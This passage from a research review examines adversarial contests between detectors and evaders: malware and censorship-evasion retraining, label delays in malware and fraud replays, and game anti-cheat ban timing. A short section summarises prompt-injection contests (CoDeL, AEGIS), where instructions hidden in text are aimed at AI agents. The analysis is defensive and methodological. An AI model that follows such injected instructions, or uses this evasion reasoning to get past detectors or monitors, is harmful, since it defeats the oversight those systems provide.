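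Those limits affect the measured evasion rates. Before any retraining, the tool needed an average of 31 queries to the detector for each successful Strab evasion. Against the final detector it needed 3,118, a figure that probably comes from a single file. With a limit of 3,000 queries, the measured evasion rate for Strab would also have been zero. With a higher limit, the tool might have found evasions for the other two families.

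The test sets are also small. Even if a detector catches all of about 50 altered files, the true evasion rate could still be as high as 6 per cent (at 95 per cent confidence).

There is little evidence that the contests stayed settled. According to the paper, the rate for Mokes and DCRat remained at zero despite further training, but its table of rounds ends with 4 new evasions for Mokes and 155 for DCRat. Strab's late jump from 25 to 99 is too large to be chance variation in which files evaded detection. The paper also calls 1.89 per cent the best achievable rate for this kind of detector, although it tests only one multi-round training method. It would be fair to say that the tool ran out of evasions, but calling the result an equilibrium is a considerably stronger claim.

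### A contest that levelled off much higher

In *NETGUISE*, Wu, Divakaran and Gurusamy (2026) ran a contest over network traffic in which retraining helped much less. A censor's detector classifies each connection by the size, direction and timing of its first 30 packets. The evader disguises blocked traffic as a particular permitted application. It can't query the censor's detector, so it practises on its own classifier.

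Wu and colleagues tested their own evasion program and three older ones against a censor that retrained four times. Each time, the censor trained on the original traffic plus a sample of disguised traffic from the latest round only. The evader also trained afresh in every round. The table shows the share of disguised connections that the censor classified as the intended application.

| Evasion program | No retraining | 1 retraining | 2 | 3 | 4 |
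|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BAP | 18.4% | 8.2% | 5.5% | 4.8% | 4.5% |
| Amoeba | 60.1% | 28.5% | 20.8% | 17.2% | 15.8% |
| PANTS-BB | 61.5% | 32.8% | 23.5% | 19.4% | 17.8% |
| NetGuise | 82.4% | 62.8% | 52.4% | 46.8% | 43.5% |

Against NetGuise, each drop was a little over half the size of the one before. If that continued, the rate would level off at about 39 per cent. The detector, data and retraining rule were the same in every row, so the level at which a contest settles depends partly on the evasion program. A team that had tested only one program would have concluded either that retraining wins (BAP) or that it leaves a large gap (NetGuise).

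The censor's discarding of older disguises may explain the high plateau, since the malware defender kept everything and did far better. But the two contests also differed in their data, detectors and evaders. Wu and colleagues left out earlier disguises deliberately, to isolate the effect of the latest round. Rerunning their contest with cumulative retraining would show whether leaving them out caused the high plateau.

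The design could also hide a cycle, because the table gives each evader's rate only against the detector of its own round. A disguise from the start of the contest might work again on the fourth retrained detector, which had never trained on it, and steadily falling rates in the table wouldn't reveal this.

Other features of the contest favour the evader. NetGuise had access to all 30 packets before altering the first one, which is impossible for a program working on live traffic. When it had to act packet by packet, its average success against detectors that hadn't retrained fell from 82 to 33 per cent. The censor also had to decide after 30 packets. A detector that used 50 packets cut NetGuise's success to 43.6 per cent without training on any disguised traffic, about the same reduction as four retrainings achieved. NetGuise still altered only the first 30 packets in that test, so an evader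 who adapted to the longer window would probably recover some of the loss.

### Bigger changes and frozen opponents

Schroeder de Witt, Torr and colleagues (2021), in *Fixed Points in Cyber Space*, had earlier questioned whether an end to evasions means much when the evader may make only small changes. They studied detectors of botnet traffic, the messages between hijacked computers and whoever controls them. An evasion program that made a few small changes to each traffic record beat the original detector, but largely failed after the detector was retrained once on its evasions. They called this a fixed point with no attacks, but argued it was unlikely to be stable because real attackers can easily alter their traffic almost arbitrarily.

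In a separate test against a detector that never retrained, a second evasion program succeeded 0.8 per cent of the time under the tightest limit on changes and 97 per cent when the limit was a hundred times looser. The retraining experiment was not repeated with the looser limit, so the argument that the fixed point is unstable is plausible but untested. The same argument applies to the malware contest, where the tool stopped once it reached a set limit on changes.

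They also simulated a contest in which both sides learned continuously. The evader soon fooled the detector reliably, but then its success suddenly collapsed. The detector recovered briefly before its own score fell to about 0.4, where 1 means it classifies every item correctly. They could not explain why the score stayed there. Judged by the evasion rate alone, the detector would appear to have won.

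Rerunning a contest with one side frozen can show what the other side contributes. *CoDeL* (2026) does this for prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in text an AI agent will read. When both sides adapted, the attacker's success rate fell from 29 to 3 per cent over ten rounds. When only the defence adapted, against a fixed set of attacks, the rate fell from 40 to under 5 per cent within three rounds and eventually to zero. When only the attacker adapted, the rate rose from 27 to 66 per cent. A defender who tested only against the fixed attacks would have seen very fast convergence but learned little about how the defence performs against an attacker who adapts.

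Scores can also mislead because of the opponent used for testing. In *AEGIS* (2025), another contest over prompt injection, the share of malicious articles that the detector caught rose from 8 to 84 per cent over eight iterations, yet the attacks succeeded at least 96 per cent of the time throughout. Both results were possible because the researchers tested the detector on a fixed collection of articles and the attacks against a fixed defence written by people. Such scores can show that training improved each side, but not which side is ahead or whether the contest has settled.

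### Fresh evaders against frozen detectors

The re-attack by Tian and Rizoiu, mentioned earlier as a practical substitute for the duality gap, is the most informative test in this literature. Their simulated accounts chose the emotion, type and timing of each post. The accounts could observe whether the detector was still monitoring them, but not its suspicion score. In the original contests, the detector and the accounts took turns updating and had equal numbers of updates. Each sometimes trained against older versions of its opponent to stay effective against them.

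They ran several contests because evaders with the same goal ended up behaving differently depending on how they started. Some started by imitating accounts from real influence campaigns. Others had additional training before the contest, either to attract engagement (reactions from other users) or to evade a fixed detector.

For the re-attack, a fresh evader of each kind trained for 100 iterations against each frozen detector. The table gives the miss rate for the original evader and then for the fresh one, averaged over five runs.

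| Frozen detector | Evader imitating real accounts | Evader first trained for engagement | Evader first trained to evade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on archived campaigns only | 41% → 78% | 28% → 52% | 46% → 81% |
| Trained in contests with evaders first trained to evade | 33% → 64% | 24% → 41% | 19% → 31% |
| Trained on evaders from all contests, in random order | 22% → 37% | 17% → 26% | 21% → 34% |
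| Trained on evaders from all contests, easiest first | 15% → 23% | 12% → 18% | 16% → 22% |

The miss rate rose in all twelve cases. The second row is the most relevant to convergence because its detector was the product of a contest. The original evaders had stopped improving even though better evasions were still available, so the contest had ended well short of an equilibrium.

Tian and Rizoiu produced the best detector outside a live contest, by freezing the final evaders from ten contests and training a new detector on them, starting with the easiest. Its miss rate rose by only 6 to 8 points. Training order seems to matter, since training on the same evaders in random order produced a weaker detector.

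A fresh evader is still similar to the earlier ones, because all of these evaders had the same three choices to make for each post and a fixed language model wrote the text. Those that imitated real accounts were also penalised for straying too far from the behaviour they had copied. Without this penalty they evaded detection 5 to 8 points more often, but resembled the real campaigns much less. The re-attack therefore tests whether the search had exhausted a given set of moves, and provides little evidence about moves outside it.

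The evader's goal also affects the result. Accounts trained only to attract engagement became easier to catch, with a fixed detector's score against them rising from 0.73 to 0.92 (where 1 is perfect). They had learned to retweet emotional posts in quick succession, as many of the archived campaigns did. Real operators presumably want to attract an audience as well as avoid detection, so tests with evaders trained only to avoid detection may overstate how well real operators would do.

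### Simulated changes and real files

Many retraining experiments, including those with RAD, alter an item's numerical features without building a working file. This takes much less work, but the altered numbers may not correspond to any file an evader could make. Berger, Dvir and colleagues (2022), in *Do You Think You Can Hold Me?*, tested whether such training protects against real modified files. They retrained copies of three Android malware detectors on features altered by two simulation methods, and other copies on working apps modified to evade detection. They then tested every version on 100 modified apps per attack.

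The largest difference was for MaMaDroid, a detector that looks at how the parts of an app call one another. It caught none of the modified apps either before retraining or after training on simulated changes. After training on real modified apps, it caught 77 per cent under one attack and 96 per cent under another.

Simulation helped somewhat for Drebin, a detector that checks for particular permissions and commands. Under one attack, it raised Drebin's detection rate from 42 per cent to 53 or 55 per cent, depending on the simulation method, while training on real apps raised it to 88 per cent. But in a neural-network version of Drebin, one simulation method lowered detection under the same attack from 61 to 50 per cent.

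Retraining on real modified files isn't a complete answer either, because the next evader may use a different attack. Berger and colleagues retrained each detector on one attack and tested it on the others. The original Drebin usually improved, in one case by 45 percentage points. But after the neural version was retrained on either of two attacks that altered an app's code, its detection of an attack on permissions fell from 58 to 51 per cent. The drop may be partly due to chance, since the paper gives the same detector's initial rate under this attack as both 61 and 58 per cent. Still, retraining on the code attacks clearly didn't improve detection of the permissions attack, while retraining on the permissions attack itself added 19 points.

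The attacks in this study did not change in response to the detector, so it isn't a full contest. It measures how well a retrained detector protects against attacks outside its training examples, which the malware contest of Jurečková and colleagues could not measure because it used a single tool.

### How the experiments favour the detector

If only one tool is used to alter malware, a detector can learn to recognise the tool instead of the malware. In the malware contest, the altered files were all malicious and the benign ones were all untouched, so a detector that flagged anything with the tool's traces would have scored perfectly. It might then have failed against another tool or raised false alarms on legitimate software with similar alterations. Tian and Rizoiu checked for a version of this problem by removing the features that described a post's text and, in a separate test, passing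 ordinary users' posts through the language model that wrote the evaders' posts. Neither change moved any main result by more than 2 points, so their detector was probably responding to behaviour.

If the tool can make only finitely many versions of each file, new evasions must eventually run out, as with RAD, whether or not the evasion rate is low by then. The meaningful result is therefore the low final evasion rates, not the end of new evasions. An evader who can add new versions, as people do, could restart the contest at any point.

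*REPLICANT* varies this part of the design on a much larger scale. Each of its 560 hardened malware detectors went through 15 rounds of retraining. The training used two sets of permitted changes, and the attacks that followed used six. This allows a comparison between evaders that stay within the changes the defender anticipated and evaders that don't.

Instant, correct labels help the defender even more. The malware contest immediately added every successful evasion to the training data, labelled as malware. The final rates also leave out evasions that succeeded earlier in the contest. According to the published counts, the tool produced 278 successful evasions for Mokes, 371 for Strab and 465 for DCRat. In real use, each would be malware that had reached a victim, and more would follow while the defender waited for labels.

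Finally, a few rounds are not enough to rule out a cycle. When both sides of the two-trait game respond to the full record of past play, the first complete cycle takes 10 rounds and the second takes 26. None of the malware contests lasted more than five rounds. The final malware detectors, unlike the network-traffic detectors, had trained on all the earlier evasions, which makes a simple return to an old disguise unlikely.

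Short series can also suggest change where there is none. In *Peer Pressure* (2026), a contest between AI attackers and defenders over the security of code, the evasion rate over six successive periods was 50, 25, 75, 67, 50 and 0 per cent. Each period contained only two to four usable rounds, so an attacker with a constant 45 per cent chance of success could easily produce the same range. Such an attacker would also fail in all three rounds of the last period 17 per cent of the time, so the paper does not claim convergence.

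The same caution applies to the swings in *Can We End the Cat-and-Mouse Game?* (2025). The study simulated phishing with language models and gave the simulated victim a summary of the tricks used so far after every round. The victim's average likelihood of visiting the phishing site rose and fell from round to round, while the summaries became more stable and more generic. The paper attributes this to an inherent advantage for attackers. Rerunning the simulation with a frozen attacker, as in *CoDeL*, would show how much of the swing comes from adaptation.

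## Label delay and retraining interval in replays of recorded data

Replays of recorded data can delay labels by days or months, which laboratory contests rarely do. The detector classifies archived items in date order, each before its label is available, and each retraining uses only the labels that have arrived by then. *Concept Drift Detection and Adaptive Retraining of Malware Classification Models* (2026) compares never retraining, retraining at fixed intervals, and retraining only when a test detects drift, a change in the data that makes older training examples less reliable.

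Recorded evaders can't react to the detector under test. Suppose every detector in use checked trait A while the archive was growing, so the archive is full of items with A disguised. In a replay, a detector that checks trait B would catch them all, however rarely the experimenter retrained it, whereas live evaders would have started to disguise B. Archives do contain reactions to other detectors. According to *Trident* (2026), malware authors often submit early versions of their programs to public scanning services and modify them until no scanner flags them.

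### Where the delay comes from

*Evaluating the Efficacy of Instance Incremental vs. Batch Learning* (Amekoe, Lebbah and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes labels that arrive immediately, after a finite delay, or never. A finite delay can be the same for every item or vary at random. Fraud data have both kinds of delay, because fraud is usually discovered within days, while banks count all other transactions as genuine once a fixed period has passed.

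The delay can also depend on the detector's output. If a bank's investigators check only flagged payments, they discover false alarms quickly, but a missed fraud has no label until a victim complains, which may never happen. An experimenter can imitate this by hiding the labels of items that the detector passed. The labels available for retraining then depend on the detector, even though the recorded items are fixed.

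Malware researchers often take labels from VirusTotal, which scans each file with more than sixty antivirus engines. Ceschin, Gomes and colleagues (2020) report in *Machine Learning (In) Security* that these labels may take 20 or 30 days to settle, because vendors first give a new threat a generic label and refine it later. They also cite a study in which antivirus products took about 19 days to detect most new threats. Security companies can get their own labels by running files in a sandbox (an isolated machine that records what a program does) or asking an analyst, but files have to wait in a queue for either one.

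Banks learn which card payments were fraudulent mainly from their customers. A cardholder may report a strange payment at once, or dispute it weeks later and trigger a chargeback, which reverses the payment. Frauds that nobody notices eventually enter the training data labelled as genuine.

### Exposure to malware while labels are late

Botacin and Gomes's *Towards more realistic evaluations* contains the most detailed replay of label delay in malware detection. They ordered about 125,000 Android apps by first appearance and divided them into 250 epochs of 500. A fast classifier classified each app, and an "oracle" standing in for a sandbox supplied the true label later. A drift detector compared the two labels and triggered retraining when they diverged. Every detector they report had a false-alarm rate below 1 per cent.

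They measured exposure, which counts a malicious app once for every epoch in which the detector misses it:

$$\text{exposure} = \sum_{d=1}^{D}\sum_{s} \mathrm{FN}(s,d),$$

where $\mathrm{FN}(s,d)$ is 1 if app $s$ has appeared by epoch $d$ and the detector then in use misses it. An app that goes undetected for 30 epochs adds 30 points. If a retrained detector catches it after that, the count stops but the 30 points remain. The measure therefore reflects how long an evasion works, which an ordinary evasion rate doesn't.

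Botacin and Gomes found that retraining after drift alarms cut exposure by about half when labels were immediate. Labels had to arrive 81 epochs late with one drift detector and 61 with another, between a quarter and a third of the whole stream, before exposure rose by about 50 per cent from that level. With longer delays, retraining was no better than never retraining. Botacin and Gomes don't specify how long an epoch lasts in practice, so these delays can't be converted into days.

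The size of the effect is also uncertain. The paper reports an increase of 50,000 points for every ten epochs of delay and equates this with 6.66 per cent of total exposure, so the total is about 750,000. At that rate, the increase over 81 epochs would be about 400,000 points. This is more than half the total, so it can't be a 50 per cent rise on a smaller starting figure. The 50 per cent may instead be a share of the maximum.

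A second experiment let the delay arise from limited sandbox capacity. Apps that didn't fit in one epoch waited for the next. Botacin and Gomes then found the fixed delay that would have produced about the same exposure:

| Sandbox capacity, as a share of incoming apps | Equivalent delay | Equivalent delay with provisional labels |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 epoch | 1 epoch |
| 90% | 11 epochs | 1 epoch |
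| 70% | 31 epochs | 1 epoch |
| 50% | 51 epochs | 41 epochs |
| 30% | 81 epochs | 71 epochs |
| 10% | over 100 epochs | 71 epochs |

Even a small shortfall in sandbox capacity causes a long delay because the backlog accumulates. At 90 per cent capacity, the sandbox falls another 50 apps behind in every epoch, and by the end 12,500 apps are waiting. The defender then has no fixed label delay, and retraining more often would not shorten the queue.

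The provisional labels in the last column came from a second classifier and were used until the oracle's labels arrived. This classifier was a copy of the main one, trained without discarding benign apps to balance the classes. Botacin and Gomes put the average reduction in exposure at about 30 per cent. Elsewhere in the paper, they say the loss fell to 30 per cent of its original value, which would be a 70 per cent reduction.

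Their comparison of queue sizes suggests a smaller benefit. When the oracle could check only 10 of the 500 apps per epoch, provisional labels cut exposure from 172 to 143 per cent of the ideal case, a reduction of about a sixth. When it could check 200, they raised exposure from 114 to 122 per cent. Provisional labels are useful when true labels are very scarce, but their errors do more harm than good when the oracle has enough capacity. The second classifier also needed retraining, or its labels became unreliable.

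### Checking only the doubtful items

Queueing every app for the sandbox mostly worked better in Botacin and Gomes's tests than queueing only doubtful ones, although they recommend the selective approach when the queue is short. With room for 50 apps per epoch, exposure was 139 per cent of the ideal when every app joined the queue, 150 per cent when only apps with a confidence below 80 per cent did, and 174 per cent with a cutoff of 60 per cent. Queueing everything was also best at every larger capacity they tested.

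One likely reason is that the detector often makes its worst misses with high confidence. It classifies a well-disguised app as clearly benign, so a rule that selects only uncertain cases for review skips the app, and the drift detector receives no label showing the mistake.

### Drift alarms can stop helping after a day

Ceschin and colleagues replayed a sample of almost 350,000 Android apps to an adaptive random forest, which learns from each new label as it arrives. One version also had a drift detector, which replaces outdated parts of the model when errors increase. This version did much better than the one without a detector when labels were immediate. When labels arrived a day late, its precision (the share of flagged apps that really are malicious) fell by half, and the version without a detector did better overall.

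This result looks much worse for drift alarms than that of Botacin and Gomes, whose alarms remained useful for dozens of epochs, because the two experiments used different baselines. Botacin and Gomes compared their alarms with a detector that never learned anything new, while both versions in the experiment by Ceschin and colleagues kept learning. A day's delay can therefore remove a drift alarm's advantage over steady updating without removing the advantage of updating.

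The benefit of retraining also depends on which parts of the detector are updated. Many detectors turn an app into numbers using a fixed vocabulary of permissions, libraries and commands, so they can't represent a library that appeared later. In a test with immediate labels, rebuilding the vocabulary after each alarm raised the detector's F1 score from 65.9 to 75.1 out of 100. F1 combines precision with recall, the share of malicious items that the detector flags. In terms of the two-trait game, a detector retrained with an old vocabulary can't learn to check trait C.

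### Continuous and monthly updating in fraud detection

Continuous updating seems suited to fraud detection because some labels arrive within days. Amekoe and colleagues tested this on about 6.5 million account numbers added at a bank between September 2021 and August 2022. The task was to predict which accounts would receive fraudulent transfers within 30 days, and about one in a thousand did. Continuous learners used each fraud label as soon as it arrived, while monthly learners were trained only after a whole month's labels were complete. A monthly model trained on September's accounts therefore went into use in early November.

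The scores below are areas under the precision–recall curve, averaged over eight months. They measure how well a detector ranks fraudulent accounts above genuine ones. A random ranking would score about 0.1 out of 100.

| Update schedule | Ensemble of trees | Single tree |
|---|---|---|
| Continuous | 14.2 | 8.8 |
| Never, after three months of initial training | 19.9 | 6.8 |
| Monthly, on the latest month | 19.2 | 8.0 |
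| Monthly, on the latest three months | 23.4 | 11.9 |

The continuous and monthly rows use different learning algorithms, so update frequency alone doesn't explain the gap between 14.2 and 23.4. The other ensemble rows all use XGBoost and are easier to interpret. Monthly retraining on the latest month did no better than never retraining, while monthly retraining on three months of data beat the one-month version in all seven months in which the two could differ. A single month contains only about 500 frauds, and discarding the older ones hurt performance as much as the fresher data helped.

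A neural network in the same study kept most of the benefit of older data without storing all of it. It scored 15.7 when retrained from scratch on the latest month and 18.3 when each update started from the previous month's weights, close to the 18.9 it reached with three months of data. These results agree with the malware replays of Rahman and colleagues, where discarding old samples roughly doubled the error rate.

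Drift detection also did badly here. A continuously updated tree averaged 2.0 with a drift detector and 8.8 without one. Amekoe and colleagues suggest that the alarms respond mostly to errors on genuine accounts, which are far more common, and so may remove branches that recognise rare kinds of fraud that later return.

In tests on artificial data streams, with average label delays of up to 70,000 items in a stream of a million, longer delays slowed recovery after each change in the data. When the changes were mild, delay did very little harm, and a few models did slightly better with late labels. At every delay, the best periodically retrained learner usually matched or beat the best continuously updated one.

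### Training on the detector's own labels

A defender who can't wait for labels can have the detector label new items, then retrain it on the labels with the highest confidence scores as if they were true. *ADAPT* (Alam, Piplai and Rastogi, 2025) updated malware detectors this way every month, using separate confidence thresholds for malware and benign files because malware changes faster. *Label-efficient Training Updates for Malware Detection over Time* (Minnei, Manca and colleagues, 2026) tested simpler versions and concluded that retraining on self-assigned labels alone is worse than not retraining.

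The table gives F1 scores from both studies. For Minnei and colleagues, the column for the detector's own labels shows the best result among the settings they tried.

| Test data and detector | No retraining | Own labels | True labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alam and colleagues: Android 2020–21, XGBoost | 44.9 | 57.1 | 68.3 |
| Alam and colleagues: Android 2013–18, neural network | 57.0 | 76.8 | 89.0 |
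| Alam and colleagues: Windows 2018, random forest | 86.3 | 86.2 | 87.1 |
| Minnei and colleagues: Android 2020–22, random forest | 78.1 | 78.0 | 86.1 |
| Minnei and colleagues: Windows 2017–18, random forest | 66.3 | 60.9 | 91.4 |

The studies disagree less in their results than in their conclusions. Alam and colleagues recovered half or more of the gain from true labels on Android, but their random forest gained nothing on Windows files. They also chose their thresholds and other settings using true labels from the months after the initial training period, which gave the detector some information about later malware. Minnei and colleagues instead made the detector label a fixed share of each batch, from 10 to 80 per cent, and the largest shares gave the worst results on the Windows files.

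The method fails when the detector is confidently wrong. A malicious file that it misses enters the training data labeled benign, which makes the next detector even more likely to miss it.

### Labelling a small share of the data

Analysts can get much of the benefit of full labelling by carefully choosing which files to label. In the Windows replay by Minnei and colleagues, monthly retraining with true labels for 10 per cent of the new files gave an F1 of 90.4 with the best selection method and 86.5 with random selection, compared with 91.4 when all files were labelled. With 1 per cent labelled, the best method scored 78.3 and the worst 64.8, below the 66.3 for a detector that was never retrained. On Android, one detector scored slightly higher with 10 per cent of the files labelled than with all of them labelled (86.3 against 85.4).

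Even a 10 per cent budget would require three or four full-time analysts. The Windows archive has 1.5 million files over two years, or about 62,500 a month. If an analyst can check 80 files a day, a figure that Botacin and Gomes quote, checking 10 per cent of them would take 78 working days a month.

For smaller labelling budgets, Minnei and colleagues first updated the detector with analysts' labels, then let it label more files by itself. This helped most when analysts labelled less than 2 per cent of files, and added little once they labelled 10 per cent. *CITADEL* (2025) likewise combines labels for a few chosen files with labels that its detector assigns with high confidence.

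These budgets worked much better than the 10 per cent sandbox queue of Botacin and Gomes, probably because the chosen labels arrived before the next retraining and because retraining followed a fixed schedule (monthly for Windows files, quarterly for Android apps) instead of waiting for an alarm. The replays by Minnei and colleagues therefore show how few labels a defender needs, but leave out the time analysts take to produce them.

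### When a shorter delay made things worse

Sadeghian, Shafaei and colleagues (2026), in *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?*, found that getting labels earlier doesn't always help. Their 13 data streams come from areas such as electricity prices, weather and insect sensors, and none involves an evader. Their policy retrains a model only if there has been a drift alarm, enough labels have arrived and accuracy has fallen. It then tries the new model on a fifth of the incoming items and returns to the old one if the new one does worse.

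The standard label delay was 800 items. Across four streams, cutting the delay to 200 raised the average score (correct predictions minus penalties for retraining, alerts and rollbacks) by 2,447 points, and cutting the delay to zero raised it by 1,796, both gains of between 2 and 3 per cent. On two insect-sensor streams, cutting the delay to zero lowered the average score by 21,179 points, or about 11 per cent.

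The delay affects when the alarm goes off, which items are used to train the new model and which are used to test it. Earlier labels can therefore lead the policy to train on a less useful stretch of data, or to reject a model that would have done well later. Other settings had equally unpredictable effects, and several had opposite effects on different streams. The result applies to this complicated policy and doesn't show that simple monthly retraining would do worse with faster labels. When retraining required few resources, the two simplest policies, retraining every 2,700 items and retraining after every alarm, did best on all the streams where the data changed.

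### The retraining interval and live evaders

Replays support regular retraining when the data change a lot. In the Windows archive, for example, monthly updates with full labels raised F1 from 66 to 91. Replays provide much less evidence about the best interval, because none of the experiments whose results are given above varies the interval while keeping the learning algorithm, training data and label delay fixed. The timing model's prediction that a day of label delay does twice as much harm as a day added to the interval therefore remains untested.

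For a bank with 500 known frauds a month, keeping older cases looks more valuable than retraining sooner. Phishing detectors probably need shorter retraining intervals, since Ceschin and colleagues report that 68 per cent of the phishing emails Gmail blocks differ from one day to the next.

A live evader would probably make all these detectors perform worse, so a replay overstates how long a retrained detector stays accurate. Wrong labels also hide some failures. If no scanner ever recognised a malicious file, the archive lists it as benign, and a detector that catches it is scored as raising a false alarm.

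Evaders could also exploit the label delay and the way labels are assigned, and a replay underestimates the damage from both. Once evaders find a disguise that works, they can send as many items as possible before the first labels arrive, whereas archived items keep their recorded dates. When labels are selective or self-assigned, evaders who make malware look convincingly benign can keep it away from the analysts and get it into the training data with the wrong label.

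The benefit of faster labels and shorter retraining intervals could be larger or smaller than replays suggest. As in the timing model, the benefit shrinks if evaders keep disguises in reserve and grows if new disguises are expensive to make.

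## Response times and deliberate delay in operated systems

A few companies that face live evaders every day have described the contest from their side. In 2011, Stein, Chen and Mangla, in *Facebook Immune System*, described software that checked 25 billion user actions a day for phishing, spam and fake accounts. They divide each round into four phases:

1. Attack: the attack is running and Facebook hasn't noticed it.
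2. Detect: Facebook has noticed the attack but is still training a model or uploading new patterns, so the attack still works.
3. Defense: Facebook is blocking the attack and the attacker hasn't noticed.
4. Mutate: the attacker has noticed and is looking for a way around the block.

The attacker controls Attack and Detect, the phases in which the attack gets through, and the defender controls Defense and Mutate. Facebook therefore tried to shorten the first two phases and lengthen the last two. In the timing model from the section on update speed, Defense and Mutate together make up $A$, the time an evader needs to get through again. A defender can lengthen $A$ by keeping attackers from noticing the block or by making the necessary changes harder to make.

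Facebook hid its responses from attackers and used features that were hard for them to change. A suspected phishing account could still see the messages it had sent, but the intended victim and everyone else could not. In the paper's example of hard changes, phishers first sent messages with predictable subject lines. When Facebook filtered these, the phishers inserted punctuation, HTML tags and images. Facebook then used spam reports and IP addresses, which forced the attackers to send through proxies and networks of hijacked computers. That attack ended, but similar ones continued. Phishers also used proxies and hijacked computers to evade classifiers that checked where people logged in from, so even features that were hard to change eventually stopped working.

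One phishing campaign in the paper began with a few accounts and grew exponentially within a couple of hours, because each stolen account sent more phishing messages. Facebook detected it in hour 8, and the volume fell as owners got their accounts back. The timing model includes only how long an evasion works, so it understates the value of speed against an attack that spreads like this. If the volume doubles every two hours, detecting the attack two hours earlier halves its peak. Stein and colleagues would therefore prefer a 2 per cent false-positive rate today, while an attack affects 1,000 users, to a 1 per cent rate tomorrow, when it affects 100,000.

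Facebook's fastest and simplest signals were counters, such as how often a link had appeared in the past hour, and they updated within 15 milliseconds. Signals that combined a whole day's posts could be a day old, but attackers found them harder to adapt to. Relying on the counters shortens the Attack phase, while relying on the slower signals lengthens the Mutate phase.

Stein and colleagues write that the cycle can repeat indefinitely, although a particular attack ends when it stops being profitable. Catching a fake account early reduces what it can earn, and so what its owner can afford to spend on the next one.

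### Why an operator might wait

Online games have the most detailed public explanations of deliberate delay. Much anti-cheat software uses hand-written checks instead of retrained classifiers, but its operators must also decide when to respond. Riot Games, the maker of VALORANT and League of Legends, uses an anti-cheat program called Vanguard. In *Vanguard hits new ‘Bans-Per-Second’ record*, Koskinas explains that blocking a cheating method outright lets cheaters test one version after another until something works. Riot therefore hides and delays some of its responses so that each test takes longer.

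Suppose a cheat has ten components and the detector recognizes one of them. If bans are immediate, the developer can find that component in at most four tests, perhaps in an afternoon, by removing half of the remaining candidates each time and checking whether the account is banned. If bans come once a month, the same four tests take four months. The developer could instead run ten accounts at once, each with a different component removed, and find the answer in a single round of bans. Delay therefore works better when extra accounts are expensive, and Riot tries to raise their cost by banning hardware as well as accounts.

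In a post from before Vanguard's release on League of Legends, Koskinas, who also writes as mirageofpenguins, describes how Riot decides between blocking and waiting. Riot blocks a cheating method where it can, but if a block would reveal too much about how the detection works, it silently records the cheating and bans the account later. In 2023 Riot also hid traps in the game's code. Each worked only once, because cheaters examined every ban closely and soon found the cause.

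After the release, mirageofpenguins wrote in */dev*, a developer blog, that League of Legends cheaters were lasting fewer than 10 games before a ban, down from more than 45, and that the remaining delay was "mostly deliberate". Riot also tracks the time between a cheat's first appearance and its first detection. Banning faster reduces the number of games cheaters play before a ban, but it prompts cheat developers to update sooner, which can lengthen the time to detection.

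Whether delaying bans helps depends on how much it slows the cheat's developer. If a cheat works for three days before the bans and its developer then needs three days to fix it, the cheat works half the time. Delaying the bans by another three days doubles the time the cheat works, so the delay helps only if the fix then takes more than six days. Riot's figures show how long cheaters last before a ban, but not how much longer developers take to fix a cheat when bans are delayed.

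Some grouped bans result from a long Detect phase rather than a tactical choice to delay. Blizzard says it bans Overwatch cheaters in waves of tens of thousands because sophisticated cheats take a long time to analyse. Blizzard would presumably shorten this phase if it could.

### Harm while the operator waits

When Facebook hid messages, it protected the victim immediately and delayed only the attacker's discovery of the block. Delaying a ban also delays the protection of other players. In 2024, the median VALORANT cheater completed six games before being banned, facing up to 30 different opponents at five per game.

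Fast bans also have a drawback. Koskinas reports that cheaters who expect to lose an account within a few games now cheat as blatantly as possible while they have it, which players call ragehacking. Riot responded by restoring the ranking points that other players had lost in games with a cheater. This corrects the rankings, but those players still had to play the games.

Activision's *RICOCHET Anti-Cheat™ Progress Report* (2022) describes leaving detected cheaters in its game Call of Duty so that engineers could study their methods. To limit the harm they did, the game reduced the damage from their shots, made other players invisible to them, or took away their weapons. These measures protect other players sooner than a delayed ban does, but they conceal detection poorly. Activision notes that a cheater whose shots do little damage eventually realises why. Riot decided against building such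 features, preferring to spend its engineers' time on preventing cheats.

Activision has since put more emphasis on speed. In 2022 it issued bans daily and often in large waves. Biazzi reports in *Activision wants to ban cheaters in Black Ops 6 “within one hour”* that in October 2024 the company aimed to remove cheaters within an hour of their first match. During a test release of Black Ops 6, it had cut the number of matches cheaters completed from ten to five. In its *RICOCHET Anti-Cheat™ Update* (2024), Activision says that bans had become hourly by December and admits that its protections fell short when a new season of ranked play began.

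The most impressive figures come from the next game's test release, in October 2025. Pure Xbox's *Activision Lays Into Black Ops 7 Hackers* (2025) reprints Activision's statement that it stopped 97 per cent of cheaters within 30 minutes of their first sign-in, and that fewer than 1 per cent of cheating attempts reached a match. Cheat sellers were labelling their own products "unusable" or "detected". By Riot's reasoning, such fast bans should also help cheat developers work out how they were detected, but a short test release leaves them little time to use the information. Activision also claimed to have helped shut down more than 40 cheat developers and resellers, though PC Gamer wondered whether some had just gone further underground.

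The 97 per cent can include only cheaters whom Activision eventually identified. Four months later, Activision's *RICOCHET Anti-Cheat™ Update* (2026) announced new detections for devices that sit between a controller and the game and correct the player's aim. The company called these devices a known and persistent problem. Anyone who used one undetected during the October test would be missing from the figure.

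These devices have no fixed signature because their users can reconfigure them. Activision therefore looks at the timing and consistency of the inputs, starting with the most common configurations. Like Facebook's use of IP addresses, this relies on something that should be harder to change, but cheaters can try to change it too. Before Vanguard came to League of Legends, mirageofpenguins estimated that the best models could identify around 30 to 50 per cent of cheats from player input alone, and reported that some aiming programs already imitated human movement.

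### What happened when updates stopped

Riot's holiday breaks are the closest thing to a test of the retraining interval against live evaders. During its break around the end of 2024, the company shipped no updates, and the share of ranked VALORANT games with a cheater rose, briefly reaching 10 per cent in Brazil. After updates resumed, the worldwide share fell back below 1 per cent. The spikes coincided almost exactly with the break, and Koskinas concludes that Riot is weakest when it can't ship new detections.

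The timing supports that explanation and suggests that cheaters can exploit a pause within weeks. But Riot was also short of staff during the break, and more people may play, and cheat, over the holidays. The effect also varied by region, even though the freeze was the same. In Brazil, many cheaters used cheap programs that find opponents by reading the screen, and these spread quickly. Riot now plans to prepare "surprise" updates before breaks. A similar approach might help other defenders who can't retrain for a while, if they can build the next detector in advance.

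The breaks also show why ban counts are hard to interpret. When the League of Legends team returned from a summer break, it banned 35,000 cheaters in under 48 hours. On a chart of bans, this would look like a sudden surge in cheating, when in fact the defence was recovering.

### Payment fraud and daily training

Payment companies publish their update times more often than fraudsters' response times. An older press release carried in Finextra's *Stripe boosts fraud prevention with Radar 2.0* describes new fraud models that the payment processor Stripe trained and evaluated every day, which doesn't necessarily mean it deployed one every day.

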